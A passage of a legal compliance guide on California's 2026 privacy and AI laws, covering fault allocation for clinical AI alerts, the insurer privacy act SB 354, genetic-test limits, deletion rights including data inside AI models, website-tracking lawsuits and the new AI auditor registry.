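The developer can point out that its alert was correct. The patient could reply that the product gave so many false alarms that nurses predictably stopped trusting it, or that the developer hid the error rate. Under a law in force since January 2026, neither the developer nor the hospital can argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

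AB 2575 covered only a failure to override, so it would not have stopped the developer from blaming the nurse's override. It would have mattered if the software had wrongly rated the patient as low risk and the nurse had relied on it. Because of the veto, the developer can argue in such a case that the nurse's failure to override was a superseding cause. That is still difficult, because the developer generally has to show that the nurse's conduct was highly unusual and unforeseeable, and a company that sells software for nurses to rely on should expect some of them to rely on it.

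Suppose the jury in the dismissed-alert example awards $900,000 for medical costs and lost income and $400,000 for pain and suffering, and assigns 30% of the fault to the nurse, 50% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. The hospital is also liable for the nurse's share, so it ultimately pays 80%, or $1,040,000, and the developer pays $260,000. The patient can collect the whole $900,000 from either company, which can then seek the other's share. For pain and suffering, each company owes only its own percentage.

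The hospital may also want to discipline the nurse. AB 2575 would have prohibited discipline based only on the override, but not discipline for the missed examination. Without that bill, the nurse has to rely on a union contract or existing laws, such as those that protect staff who report unsafe care. If software had recommended the discipline because the nurse overrode more alerts than colleagues did, the hospital would also need to check SB 947.

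## Meeting the new rules for insurers

SB 354 rewrites the Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act, which has governed insurers' use of personal information since 1981. Newsom signed the bill on September 27, 2026, as chapter 481, but the old act stays in force until the new rules start on July 1, 2028.

Most published summaries describe earlier drafts, because legislators amended the bill six times in 2026 alone, according to LegiScan's *CA SB354* (2026). GovBuddy's *SB 354* (2026) has the text as enacted. The official digest, in CalMatters' *SB 354* (2026), is accurate on dates and penalties but omits that insurers may share some data unless the customer opts out.

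### Who the act covers

The act applies only to insurance for personal, family or household purposes, such as car, home and life insurance. A policy on a company's delivery vans is outside it. Four groups have duties:

- insurance licensees, which include agents and brokers as well as insurers
- surplus line insurers, which have no California license and sell hard-to-find coverage through special brokers
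- reinsurers, which insure other insurers
- third-party service providers, meaning vendors that handle personal information for any of the other three.

The act protects California residents whose information these companies use, including insurance applicants, policyholders, claimants and beneficiaries. It does not protect an insurer's employees or job applicants in those roles, but the CCPA covers their data and SB 947 applies to the insurer as an employer. A large insurer's customer service chatbot may also fall under AB 1609.

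The act exempts title insurance. It also exempts health care providers and organizations under the federal health privacy rules, an exception that the California Hospital Association requested. However, it expressly covers health insurers licensed by the Department of Insurance, as opposed to health plans under the state's separate managed care law. Banks and securities brokers are exempt unless they also hold an insurance license, in which case the act covers only their insurance business.

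Agents and brokers do not have to follow the consent, access and correction rules if they use a client's information only to find and service the insurance the client wants. They must share it only with other licensees for that purpose, send the client a short notice within 21 days, and name every licensee that received the information if the client asks. The insurer that issues the policy must also follow the access and correction rules. An agency that gives client lists to a mortgage company would lose this exemption.

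### The privacy notice

A company must send a stand-alone privacy notice within 21 calendar days of first collecting, using or sharing someone's information. Existing customers normally get theirs at the next renewal. The notice must describe:

- the types of information, where it comes from and what the company does with it
- who receives it, and any foreign countries to which the company routinely sends it
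- the person's rights to opt in or out, see and correct information, and learn the reasons for an adverse underwriting decision.

The company can email the notice to customers who have agreed to do business electronically. It cannot send just a link or a code to scan, because the required content must be in the notice itself. Licensees must also send a notice every year. This notice can be shorter if their practices have not changed and they share data only for purposes that don't require giving the customer a choice.

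An insurer does not have to give beneficiaries and household members a notice if it got their details from the customer and uses those details only for the insurance. A surplus line insurer or reinsurer can post its notice online instead of sending it.

### When an insurer needs consent

The final text separates using information inside the company, which it calls processing, from sharing it with others. The choices below apply to sharing.

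| Customer's choice | Purposes |
|---|---|
| None | Underwriting, pricing, claims, fraud detection, customer service, legal duties, sale of the business |
| May opt out | Marketing the insurer's own products, cross-marketing to current customers, co-branded marketing with a financial institution, most sharing with affiliates, helping customers of the state's last-resort home insurer find other coverage |
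| Must opt in first | Other marketing, research shared with unaffiliated organizations, any purpose the act does not list |
| Not available | Sale of personal information |

Even when consent isn't required, sharing must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose. An insurer can send a repair shop the details of a damaged car, but not the owner's medical history, which the shop doesn't need. For co-branded marketing, the insurer may share only the person's name, address or email, age, and financial institution and account type.

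Consent must be specific. Accepting general terms of use, closing a pop-up window, or agreeing because of a manipulative design does not count. Customers must be able to choose separately for each purpose and withdraw consent by any method they could have used to give it. An insurer may not charge a higher premium or refuse coverage because of these choices.

The insurer can process information for the original purpose of collection, another compatible purpose that it disclosed, or purposes such as claims and product development.

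### Sensitive information and sales

Sensitive information includes Social Security and driver's license numbers, precise location, race, immigration status, biometrics, and health, genetic and neural data. According to the act's introductory findings, insurers will use this information only to provide the insurance a customer requested, but the binding section also allows other disclosed purposes if the customer can opt out. The rules on sharing still apply, so an insurer sending customers' health data to an outside marketer should get opt-in consent first.

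The ban on sales covers all personal information and any kind of payment, including discounts and services. The definition of a sale excludes disclosures to vendors that help provide the insurance, disclosures that the customer directs, permitted sharing with affiliates, and mergers. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that supported the bill, wanted insurers to get customers' opt-in consent before sharing data with affiliates, because some insurers belong to the same corporate families as data brokers. The final law requires only an opt-out, which does not resolve that concern.

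### Access, correction and reasons for refusals

When someone asks to see their information, the insurer must acknowledge the request within five business days and answer it within 30 business days. It must provide a copy, identify where the information came from, and name everyone who received it during the current year and at least the three calendar years before it. The insurer also has 30 business days to respond to a request for correction or deletion. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the person can add a statement to the file.

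These rights generally do not cover information connected with a claim or lawsuit until the case ends, and an insurer does not have to reveal a fraud investigation. In August 2026, legislators dropped a right to correct or delete publicly available information, according to the California Hospital Association (2026).

An adverse underwriting decision includes refusing, canceling or not renewing individually underwritten coverage. For car and home insurance, it also includes charging more because of information that differs from what the customer supplied. A high price based entirely on the customer's own answers is therefore not an adverse decision.

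When an insurer refuses, cancels or doesn't renew an individual life, health or disability policy, or most personal car and home policies, it must give specific written reasons with the decision. In other cases, it can instead tell the person how to request the reasons. A 2025 summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker describes an earlier draft, which required reasons with every adverse decision.

The person then has 90 business days to ask for the information behind the decision. The insurer must provide it within 21 business days, along with the names and addresses of the institutions that supplied it. The insurer may withhold some confidential items if it has specific grounds to suspect fraud.

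### Records and vendors

Each insurer needs a written retention policy and a schedule for deleting records. The duties start in stages.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2028 | The act begins; insurers may not introduce new systems that cannot delete individual records |
| January 1, 2029 | Deadline for the commissioner's regulations on agents and brokers |
| January 1, 2032 | Insurers must review their records at least every three years and dispose of what they no longer need |
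| July 1, 2035 | The exception for old systems that cannot delete individual records ends, unless a system is physically cut off from the internet |

Vendor contracts that a company signs, amends or renews after July 1, 2028, must limit how the vendor uses the data and require it to:

- keep the data confidential and secure, and report incidents promptly to both the insurer and the commissioner
- help with customers' requests and provide proof of compliance
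- delete the data when the work ends
- impose similar terms on subcontractors.

The insurer must also have written procedures for choosing and supervising vendors. In *California's SB 354 Could Usher in New Privacy Laws for Tech Companies*, Lawson, Ratican and colleagues advised technology suppliers to review their policies, based on an early draft of the bill. The final definition of a third-party service provider is narrower and excludes software and infrastructure companies that handle data at the insurer's direction, as well as businesses covered by the state's data broker law. An insurer should still put the same terms in its contracts with these companies, because it remains responsible for its own use and sharing of the data.

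### Penalties and private suits

After a hearing, the commissioner can impose a penalty of at least $5,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that it was breaking the act. The total for multiple violations cannot exceed $1 million. Violating a later order to stop costs at least $15,000 each time, or at least $50,000 if the violations amount to a general business practice. The commissioner can also suspend or revoke a license.

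Individuals can ask a court to enforce their rights to access, correction and reasons. They can sue for damages over an unlawful disclosure, but only for their actual loss. In either case, the court may order the loser to pay the winner's attorney's fees.

### Which regulator is in charge

Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020, divided authority over insurers' data. It required the California Privacy Protection Agency to compare the CCPA with the Insurance Code and apply to insurers only the CCPA rules that protect people more than the Insurance Code does. The Insurance Commissioner enforces the Insurance Code and has jurisdiction over rates. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act* (2026) calls the result an "inevitable patchwork of jurisdiction".

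The privacy agency's regulations on insurers, in force since January 2026, apply the CCPA to personal information that the Insurance Code does not cover. For example, the CCPA applies to data an insurer collects for advertising by tracking website visitors who have not applied for a policy. The CCPA also exempts data subject to the federal financial privacy law, which covers much of the data insurers hold about their customers.

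SB 354 is meant to end the overlap by overriding any state consumer privacy law that is "inconsistent" with it, except laws on protected health information. It gives the commissioner "primary responsibility" for insurance privacy, not the sole responsibility described in the committee's analysis. The commissioner must try to avoid conflicts with the privacy agency's regulations.

Several questions remain open:

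- **Stricter CCPA rules.** If an insurer can follow both laws at once, a court may find that they are not inconsistent. The CCPA would then still apply.
- **Marketing data.** SB 354 regulates sharing for marketing but does not treat marketing as an insurance transaction. The privacy agency's current regulations use that term to help decide when the CCPA applies.
- **Data breaches.** The CCPA lets victims of some breaches claim fixed damages without proving a loss. SB 354 excludes remedies it does not list, so insurers may argue that it blocks those claims.

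Proposition 24 also allows legislators to amend the CCPA only in ways that further its purpose. The CCPA already requires collection and use to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, but the committee thought it did not explicitly require companies to minimize data. Partly for that reason, the committee concluded that SB 354 protects people more than the CCPA in every respect. Anyone who believes that SB 354 weakens a CCPA right could therefore challenge that part of it.

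The commissioner must publish model policies, forms and contracts, but the act sets no deadline. Commissioner Ricardo Lara, who sponsored the bill, leaves office in January 2027, so a successor will write most of the rules. Until the two regulators settle which law covers which data, an insurer can record the law it applies to each type of data and follow the stricter rule where both might apply.

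### Algorithms in underwriting and claims

SB 354 does not require an insurer to tell applicants that AI assessed them, test a model for bias, or have a person review its output. Insurers can use personal information without consent to build pricing models and test underwriting algorithms, as long as they follow rate regulation, sound actuarial principles, and laws against unfair discrimination.

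The act still affects AI in two less obvious ways. Its definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone, so an applicant can probably obtain a risk score through an access request. The definition also includes personal information held in AI systems that can output it. If an insurer trains a language model on claim letters and the model can reproduce a customer's details, a deletion request may extend to the model. Testing for this before launch costs much less than retraining the model later.

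The CCPA's rules on automated decisions do not cover decisions about insurance, because the privacy agency removed insurance from the list of significant decisions before it adopted the rules.

Insurers' duties on bias come mainly from older laws, which Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara interpreted in Bulletin 2022-5 on June 30, 2022. The bulletin warns that AI and large data sets can cause unfair discrimination in marketing, pricing, underwriting, claims and fraud investigations, even when nobody intends it. One example is software that sends claims from certain inner-city ZIP codes for investigation more often. Before using AI or large data sets, an insurer must check that they comply with the law, and the data must have a sufficient actuarial connection to the risk. The bulletin creates no new penalty but describes what the department will look for.

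**Health coverage decisions.** SB 1120 has applied since January 2025 to health plans and health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and regulators can inspect the software.

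For example, software can gather the records for a requested back operation and point out that an X-ray is missing. It cannot reject the request on the grounds that similar patients usually recover without surgery. The ban lists only denying, delaying and modifying care, which suggests that software may approve a request. But the law requires a professional to make every determination of medical necessity, so an insurer should ask its regulator before automating approvals.

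No comparable law requires human review of car or home claims. SB 354's rules on giving reasons apply to underwriting decisions, not claim denials, but the state's claims regulations already require insurers to explain a denial in writing.

### Genetic tests: AB 1798

Newsom signed AB 1798 on September 30, 2026, and it became chapter 897 (CalMatters, *AB 1798*, 2026). It applies to life and disability insurers from January 1, 2027. Federal law bars genetic discrimination in group health coverage and employment but not in life or disability insurance, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

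The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1798* (2026) bars these insurers from refusing, limiting or pricing coverage based on a genetic test. They also may not require a test or ask whether an applicant or a relative has taken one. They can use a result only to rule out an adverse finding in the applicant's medical record. The result must be in that record, it cannot come from a consumer test kit, and the applicant must have given written consent or supplied the result. For instance, if a doctor's notes mention a possible inherited heart condition, a negative test could help the applicant get coverage.

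An insurer can still consider a disease that the applicant already has, even if a genetic test led to the diagnosis. The law does not treat questions about family illnesses as genetic testing, so an insurer can ask on an application form whether a parent had breast cancer, but not whether the parent tested positive for a gene linked to it.

The person concerned can receive up to $5,000 per violation, or between $1,000 and $10,000 if the misuse was knowing or a general business practice, plus actual damages. The commissioner can add penalties of up to $100,000 for each knowing violation.

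Life insurers opposed the bill. Their trade association, ACLI, argued in *Restricting Underwriting Could Cost California Taxpayers Billions* that less precise underwriting would reduce access to private coverage and push costs onto Medi-Cal, the state's public health program. People who know they have a high genetic risk may indeed buy more insurance if the insurer cannot see that risk. But the bill's final version still lets insurers use diagnoses and family history, and it dropped the restrictions on biomarker tests described in an Assembly Committee on Insurance analysis.

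AB 1798 and SB 354 both contain versions of Insurance Code sections 791.07, 791.11 and 791.12. Because Newsom signed AB 1798 later, its versions, which include the genetic limits, will apply when the new privacy act starts in 2028. A compliance team that reads only SB 354 will have the wrong text for these three sections.

### What the industry opposed and what changed

In June, the Assembly Committee on Insurance's *Insurance Information and Privacy Protection Act* (2026) identified the main difficulty, which is that insurers hold unusually intimate information that an agent, an adjuster and several vendors may have to exchange quickly to handle a single claim. Many of the later amendments addressed problems that the committee or the industry had raised.

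| Objection to earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|
| Treating internal use like sharing would be stricter than European law | Separate rules for processing and sharing |
| Small agencies would have the same duties as global insurers | Conditional relief for agents and brokers, and penalties that consider their size |
| Vendors would have to apply insurance rules to data from other industries | Vendors' duties cover only their insurance work |
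| Families could sue over errors in notices | Suits limited to access, correction, reasons and unlawful disclosures |
| "Cross-marketing" and "joint marketing" had no definition | Both defined |
| The commissioner could skip the normal rulemaking procedure | Exemption removed |

Insurers also gained time. The California Department of Insurance's early fact sheet, *Senate Bill 354 (Limón)*, gave January 1, 2026, as the starting date. Agents did not get the full small-business exemption they had requested, and their relief depends partly on whether the insurer complies. Insurers had wanted California to wait for a model law, expected in 2027, from the national association of state insurance regulators. If other states adopt a different model, national insurers will need separate procedures for California.

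### Example: a car insurer that buys risk scores

Suppose a car insurer receives 10,000 applications from Californians in August 2028. A vendor scores each applicant from 1 to 100, using official driving records, accident reports from other insurers, and data on speed, braking and location from connected cars. The insurer wants to refuse applicants who score below 30 and charge more to others who score below 50.

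**Driving data.** The insurer first checks Proposition 103, the 1988 ballot measure on insurance rates. Under this law, driving record, annual mileage and years of experience must be the main factors in car insurance prices, and the commissioner must approve rates in advance. Current regulations let insurers use a device to verify mileage, but not to price by speed or braking. Insurers must also offer a policy to anyone who qualifies as a good driver, whatever their score. SB 354 changes none of this, so the vendor builds a California version that uses only mileage from the connected cars. This version does not collect routes, because precise location is sensitive and an odometer reading is enough.

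**The vendor's offer.** The insurer can send applicants' names and license numbers to the vendor without their consent because this is part of underwriting. The vendor offers $2 off each score if it can reuse the data for advertising. Accepting would save the insurer $20,000 in August, but it would count as selling the data, which would be illegal even with applicants' consent. The contract instead limits the vendor to scoring applicants and requires it to explain which facts lowered each score.

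One applicant scores 24 because the vendor's file shows two recent at-fault accidents. If the vendor gets its information mainly from other insurers, the act bars the insurer from refusing the applicant based on that information alone. The insurer therefore contacts the companies that reported the accidents, and both confirm them. Its refusal letter cites the two accidents and their dates, because a low score alone would not be a specific reason.

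The applicant asks for the underlying records and finds that her brother was driving in one of the accidents. She sends the police report and requests a correction. The insurer corrects its file within 30 business days and notifies the vendor. SB 354 does not require the insurer to reconsider her application, but with only one at-fault accident she may now qualify as a good driver. The insurer runs the score again and offers her a policy.

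The insurer checks for bias by comparing refusal rates across neighborhoods, which is one way to follow the 2022 bulletin. It refused 210 of 3,000 applicants from mostly Black and Latino ZIP codes (7%) and 280 of the other 7,000 applicants (4%). At a 4% rate, it would have refused 90 fewer people in the first group. The insurer needs to find which input causes the gap and whether that input predicts losses. It also checks whether the vendor's accident records are wrong more often in some neighborhoods.

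If all 490 refusal letters had been vague, mentioning only a low score, the minimum penalties would have added up to $2.45 million, but the act caps the total at $1 million. If the insurer then ignored an order to stop and sent 60 more, it would face at least another $900,000, or $3 million if the commissioner found a general business practice.

Some customers use a plug-in device to record their mileage. When they return it, the insurer must delete their data within a reasonable time. The insurer may then lend the device to another customer but may not sell it.

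## Handling deletion requests, data sales and tracking lawsuits

On September 27, Newsom signed SB 923 and AB 883, which strengthen people's right to have their data deleted. He vetoed AB 1542, on sales of sensitive information. On September 30, he signed SB 690, which ends one common type of lawsuit over website tracking. The new rules start on January 1, 2027, but SB 690 also applies to some lawsuits filed before then.

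### SB 923: deleting data from any source

Until January, the CCPA lets people make a business delete only the information it collected from them. The business can keep any file it bought about them. CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency that sponsored SB 923, describes this gap in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). The new law extends the right to information collected "from or about" someone, according to the enacted text on CalMatters Digital Democracy (2026), a bill database. People still can't require a business to delete information that the CCPA exempts, such as public property records.

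After a business deletes data it bought, the seller's next file may include the same person. SB 923 therefore lets the business keep a record of the request and the minimum data it needs to make sure the information stays deleted. The business may not use that data for anything else.

The CCPA's exceptions still apply. A business can keep what it reasonably needs to complete a transaction, honor a warranty, protect security, fix errors or comply with the law. It can also keep data for internal uses the person would expect from their relationship with the business. That last exception will rarely justify keeping purchased data about someone who has never been a customer.

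A business that operates only online and deals directly with its customers must now accept requests through a web form, portal or similar online method, as well as by email. Other businesses must offer at least two methods, including a toll-free number, and must accept requests through their website if they have one.

### One deletion request, step by step

Suppose an online-only camping shop covered by the CCPA receives a deletion request from a customer in Oakland on Monday, March 1, 2027. The shop has her orders and support chats, plus a file it bought with her estimated income and hobbies. It used the chats to train a support assistant and the file to train a model that predicts who will buy a tent.

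1. **Confirm the request.** Under the CCPA regulations, the shop has 10 business days, until March 15, to confirm that it received the request and explain how it will handle it.
2. **Verify her identity.** The shop can ask her to log in to her existing account, but it could not require someone without an account to create one.
3. **Find the data.** The bought file lists people by postal address, so searching only for her email address would miss it. The shop also checks its marketing lists, training data and the customer profiles that the assistant reads when it answers questions.
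4. **Apply the exceptions.** The shop keeps the invoices it needs for tax purposes and the record of her tent's warranty. Neither reason covers her estimated income.
5. **Delete the rest and notify others.** The shop tells its service providers and contractors to delete their copies. It also notifies every company to which it sold or shared her data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The regulations let it leave backups alone until it next restores or uses them.
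6. **Keep her data from returning.** The shop keeps her name and postal address on a restricted list, and removes any match from each new file before loading it.
7. **Answer her.** The deadline is April 15. If the shop reasonably needs more time and tells her by then, it has until May 30. It should explain what it kept and why.

### Data used to train or run AI models

The customer's support chats in the shop's training set and the profile the assistant reads are ordinary records, so the shop must delete both unless an exception applies. The trained model is a harder case because SB 923's deletion section does not mention AI models. But under AB 1008, a 2024 law, the CCPA covers personal information in AI systems that can output it, as SB 354 does for insurers. If the support assistant can reproduce the customer's address, she has a good argument that the shop has not finished deleting her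 information.

The law does not specify whether the shop must then retrain the model or can just block the output. Blocking the output leaves the information in the model, while retraining after every request could be very expensive. The shop should not count on the "disproportionate effort" exception, because the regulations apply it to notifying the companies that bought the data, not to the shop's own deletion.

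It is also unclear whether the shop must delete a customer's score. The CCPA defines collecting as buying, gathering, obtaining, receiving or accessing information, and does not mention creating it. The shop could argue that it did not "collect" its prediction about the customer, but deleting the score is easier than defending that argument.

A company can limit these problems by removing names and contact details before training, recording which data went into each model, and testing whether the model reveals personal information. At the next scheduled training run, it can then leave out the data of people who have requested deletion.

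### The deletion platform and AB 883

SB 923 helps people who know which business holds their data. Most people cannot name the data brokers that sell their data, so the 2023 Delete Act created one free platform for reaching all registered brokers, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *A Milestone for Privacy* explains. Californians have been able to use the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) since January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests that August. A broker downloads the list of requests, compares it with its own records and deletes the matches. It must keep deleting new information about those people and may not sell it.

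WilmerHale reports that AB 883 requires brokers to check the platform at least every 30 days instead of every 45. A broker that misses requests can owe $200 per request per day under the Delete Act, so ignoring 500 requests for 30 days could cost $3 million.

AB 883 also gives elected state officials and judges faster deletion. The Secretary of State, local filing officers and the Judicial Council must notify them that they can use the platform, and brokers must delete their information within 10 days, according to Technology Law. Technology Law compares the rule to New Jersey's Daniel's Law, named after a judge's son who was killed by a gunman at the family's home. It does not specify when the 10 days start. If they start with the official's request, a broker that checks the platform only monthly could miss the deadline, so weekly checks are safer.

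Under the agency's regulations, a retailer can count as a broker if it sells information about its customers that it got from someone else, even though it has a direct relationship with them. Companies that do not think of themselves as brokers therefore have reason to check the regulations. Tech Policy Press reports that SB 361, a 2025 law, requires brokers to disclose whether they shared data with generative AI companies in the past year. Buyers of training data can check these disclosures.

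### Privacy settings: AB 2561

AB 2561 prohibits an operating system or application from overriding a user's privacy setting without consent, according to Technology Law. For example, if someone turns off location tracking in a shopping app, an update must not turn it back on unless they agree.

The main risk is that an update accidentally resets a user's privacy settings. Before each release, a developer can set every privacy control to its strictest option, install the update and check that the settings haven't changed. If an update replaces one setting with two, both should start at the user's earlier choice.

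### What a pen-register lawsuit claims

The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) is a 1967 wiretap law. Since 2016, its section 638.51 has also restricted "pen registers", which record where a communication is going but not its contents, and "trap and trace devices", which record where it came from. A traditional pen register lists the numbers someone dials. According to WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026), plaintiffs apply these definitions to the cookies and pixels that websites use to recognize visitors. They argue that a tracker is a pen register if, without consent, it logs a visitor's IP address, the number that directs internet traffic to a device.

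Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026) notes that courts disagree on whether the section covers routine tracking. Many companies settled anyway because of the potential damages. A successful plaintiff can recover the greater of $5,000 per violation or three times actual damages, without proving harm. Plaintiffs argued that every visit was a separate violation, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. On that theory, 2,000 visits could cost $10 million.

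CalMatters interviewed Gytahnna Loffgren, whose family's small solar company was sued for more than $35,000 over its website. Lawyers for small businesses count more than 4,000 claims in four years, plus thousands of demand letters.

### Which lawsuits SB 690 ends

Under SB 690, only the Attorney General can sue a private company under CIPA's damages provision for a pen-register or trap-and-trace violation on a website or app. GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026) contains the chaptered text, but the summary at the top of the page describes an earlier, much broader bill.

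The limit also applies to pending claims in lawsuits filed within two years before the law's operative date. A pen-register claim filed in March 2025 ends if it is still pending on January 1, 2027, but one filed in November 2024 can continue. Any other claims in an affected lawsuit continue. SB 690 does not entitle companies to recover money they have already paid in settlements.

The law does not make the tracking itself legal. It also does not mention tracking outside websites and apps, so plaintiffs may try similar claims over pixels in marketing emails.

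| CIPA section | What it restricts | Typical claim against a company | Can individuals still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 638.51 | Recording routing data | A tracker logs visitors' IP addresses | Not over websites or apps |
| 631 | Intercepting the contents of a communication in transit | A vendor captures chats, searches or form entries | Yes |
| 632 | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent | A company records a private call | Yes |
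| 632.7 | Recording calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone | A support line records callers without telling them | Yes |

Pan, Kiefer and Landis expect plaintiffs to rewrite pending pen-register claims as section 631 claims (*Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, 2026). Section 631 claims are harder to plead because the plaintiff must show that someone intercepted the contents of a communication in transit. Federal wiretap claims also remain available (Nixon Peabody, 2026).

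Cookie banners can create a separate risk of fraud claims. Some plaintiffs allege that a site kept tracking them after they clicked "reject", or placed cookies before they had answered. Pan and colleagues report that these claims have largely survived early attempts to dismiss them. A company should therefore test what its site sends after a visitor refuses, and repeat the test whenever the marketing team adds a tool.

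### Chatbots and recorded calls

When a customer types into a support chat, the words often go straight to the software supplier's servers. Plaintiffs argue that this supplier is a third party listening in. Website operators usually respond that the supplier is only a tool, like a tape recorder.

Some judges reject that defense if the supplier is able to use the conversations for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in San Francisco let callers continue a lawsuit over Google's AI software for call centers because they alleged that Google could use their calls to improve its own AI models. A company has a better defense if its contract bars the supplier from doing this and the supplier's systems comply with the contract.

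Consent is the more reliable protection. The consent notice should appear before the customer types anything and explain that the company records the chat and that a supplier receives it. AB 1609's notice that a chatbot is artificial does not disclose either fact.

A recorded announcement at the start of a phone call serves the same purpose. The California Supreme Court held in *Smith v. LoanMe* (2021) that section 632.7 applies to the people on a call as well as to eavesdroppers. The section covers calls whether or not they are confidential, so a company cannot assume that a routine call about a delivery is exempt.

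### The governor's request for a wider limit

In his signing message, which WilmerHale quotes, Newsom wrote that other parts of CIPA were "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants". Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* reports that he urged legislators to extend the limit to more website tracking claims. An earlier version of SB 690 would have done so by exempting tracking for a "commercial business purpose" from several sections, including the ban on wiretapping.

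Federal judge Vince Chhabria called CIPA a "total mess" in October 2025 and urged the legislature to rewrite it from scratch.

Opponents point to the lawsuit over Flo Health's period-tracking app, in which a jury found that Meta had violated CIPA's wiretapping provisions by collecting users' reproductive health data. Meta has appealed and could face damages of up to $8 billion, according to CalMatters. A broad exemption for commercial tracking could block similar suits. Consumers could not use the CCPA instead, because it does not let individuals sue over routine tracking. The Attorney General's office lacks the staff to police every website, according to a report for the Assembly Public Safety Committee.

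Critics also distrusted the campaign for SB 690, which featured small businesses while Meta, Amazon and Google supported the bill. The small businesses' complaints are genuine, but they mostly concern IP addresses and routine cookies. They do not justify ending private suits over health information, and a future bill could treat the two kinds of data differently.

### The veto of AB 1542

AB 1542 would have banned businesses covered by the CCPA from selling sensitive information or sharing it for targeted advertising. Examples of sensitive information in the California Legislature's *AB 1542* include Social Security numbers, precise location, health and genetic data, religion and immigration status. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, calling the "categorical ban" "a step too far", according to Law360's *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*.

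The advertising industry had asked for the veto. The Network Advertising Initiative objected in *AB 1542* (2026) that the ban would apply even when consumers had consented. This was largely correct, but the bill's text (CalMatters Digital Democracy, 2026) kept the CCPA's exception for disclosures that a consumer directs. For example, someone could still have told a fitness app to send health data to a doctor.

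Matt Schwartz of Consumer Reports called the veto "a gift to data brokers, scammers, and spammy marketers" in *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*. He argued that selling sensitive data leads to stalking and identity theft. The existing rules leave consumers to find each seller and opt out.

Businesses in California can keep selling sensitive data if they give the required notices and honor requests to opt out or limit its use. Insurers and companion chatbot operators have stricter rules. A national company also has to check other states' laws. Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey and Virginia banned or heavily restricted some of these sales in 2026, and Maryland and Oregon did so earlier.

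### AB 2564: the pricing bill that ran out of time

AB 2564, a bill on surveillance pricing, failed because the Assembly did not hold its final vote in time, according to Gizmodo's *California’s Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom’s Desk*.

The final version of the bill, in CalMatters Digital Democracy's *AB 2564* (2026), applied to retailers selling goods, so it would not have covered hotel rooms or taxi rides. It would have banned software from using personal information to set a customized price for a person or group. It would also have banned showing online shoppers randomly different prices, a common way of testing prices.

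| Practice | Under the final version |
|---|---|
| Charging more because bought data suggests that a shopper has a new baby | Banned |
| Showing app users random prices for the same tent | Banned |
| A public sale with the same terms for everyone | Allowed |
| A price difference based only on the cost of supplying each customer | Allowed |
| The same discount for everyone who left a particular item in their cart | Allowed |
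| A cart discount that also depends on a shopper's estimated income | Banned |
| Discounts for students, veterans or loyalty members | Allowed with equal terms and the required disclosures |

The California Retailers Association called the bill "overly broad" and said it endangered rewards programs. The final text protected most ordinary discounts, but a retailer often had to show that it had not combined the fact that qualified a shopper for the discount with other personal data. That would have been difficult for stores whose software combines everything they know about a shopper. Senator Catherine Blakespear replied that stores had offered coupons for most of modern history without surveillance. She worried that they would inflate a customized price and then pretend to discount it. The bill addressed this by requiring a customized discount to bring the price below a genuine, publicly disclosed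 market price.

Retailers can still personalize prices, but the Attorney General announced in January 2026 that the state would apply existing privacy laws to surveillance pricing (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The CCPA requires a business to use personal information in ways compatible with the purposes it disclosed. If a store collected an address only for delivery, using it to raise the customer's price would be hard to defend.

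## Preparing for independent AI audits

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws about the people who audit AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state identifies independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Neither law requires companies to have an audit, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws still matter to companies that must have an audit under another law, or that want one to satisfy a customer, an insurer or their board.

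### What counts as a covered AI audit

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has set up for an AI system and needs in order to comply with state law. This includes a review of whether managers corroborate dismissals under SB 947. It generally doesn't include a test of how accurately a chatbot answers questions or a check against a voluntary international standard.

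The definition includes audits that a company buys voluntarily. The 2025 version of AB 1405 was narrower and covered auditing under state statutes, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

It is less clear whether the law applies to a company's own staff. The chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered AI audit, but only AI auditors can register, and they by definition work on behalf of a third party. An internal audit team could not register, so legislators probably did not mean to ban its work. Outside consultants and law firms have more reason to worry, because a "compliance assessment" of a client's software may count as an audit even if they don't call it one.

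### Rules for registered auditors: AB 1405

The state's Government Operations Agency will run the registry of AI auditors and must open it by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Auditors must pay an annual fee, list the California laws they audit under, and provide a standard operating procedure that identifies the standards they apply. The law requires no exam or minimum experience, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not a state endorsement.

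A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- evaluate its own work, such as controls it designed or operated for the client
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier draft barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterward, but the final law has no waiting period.

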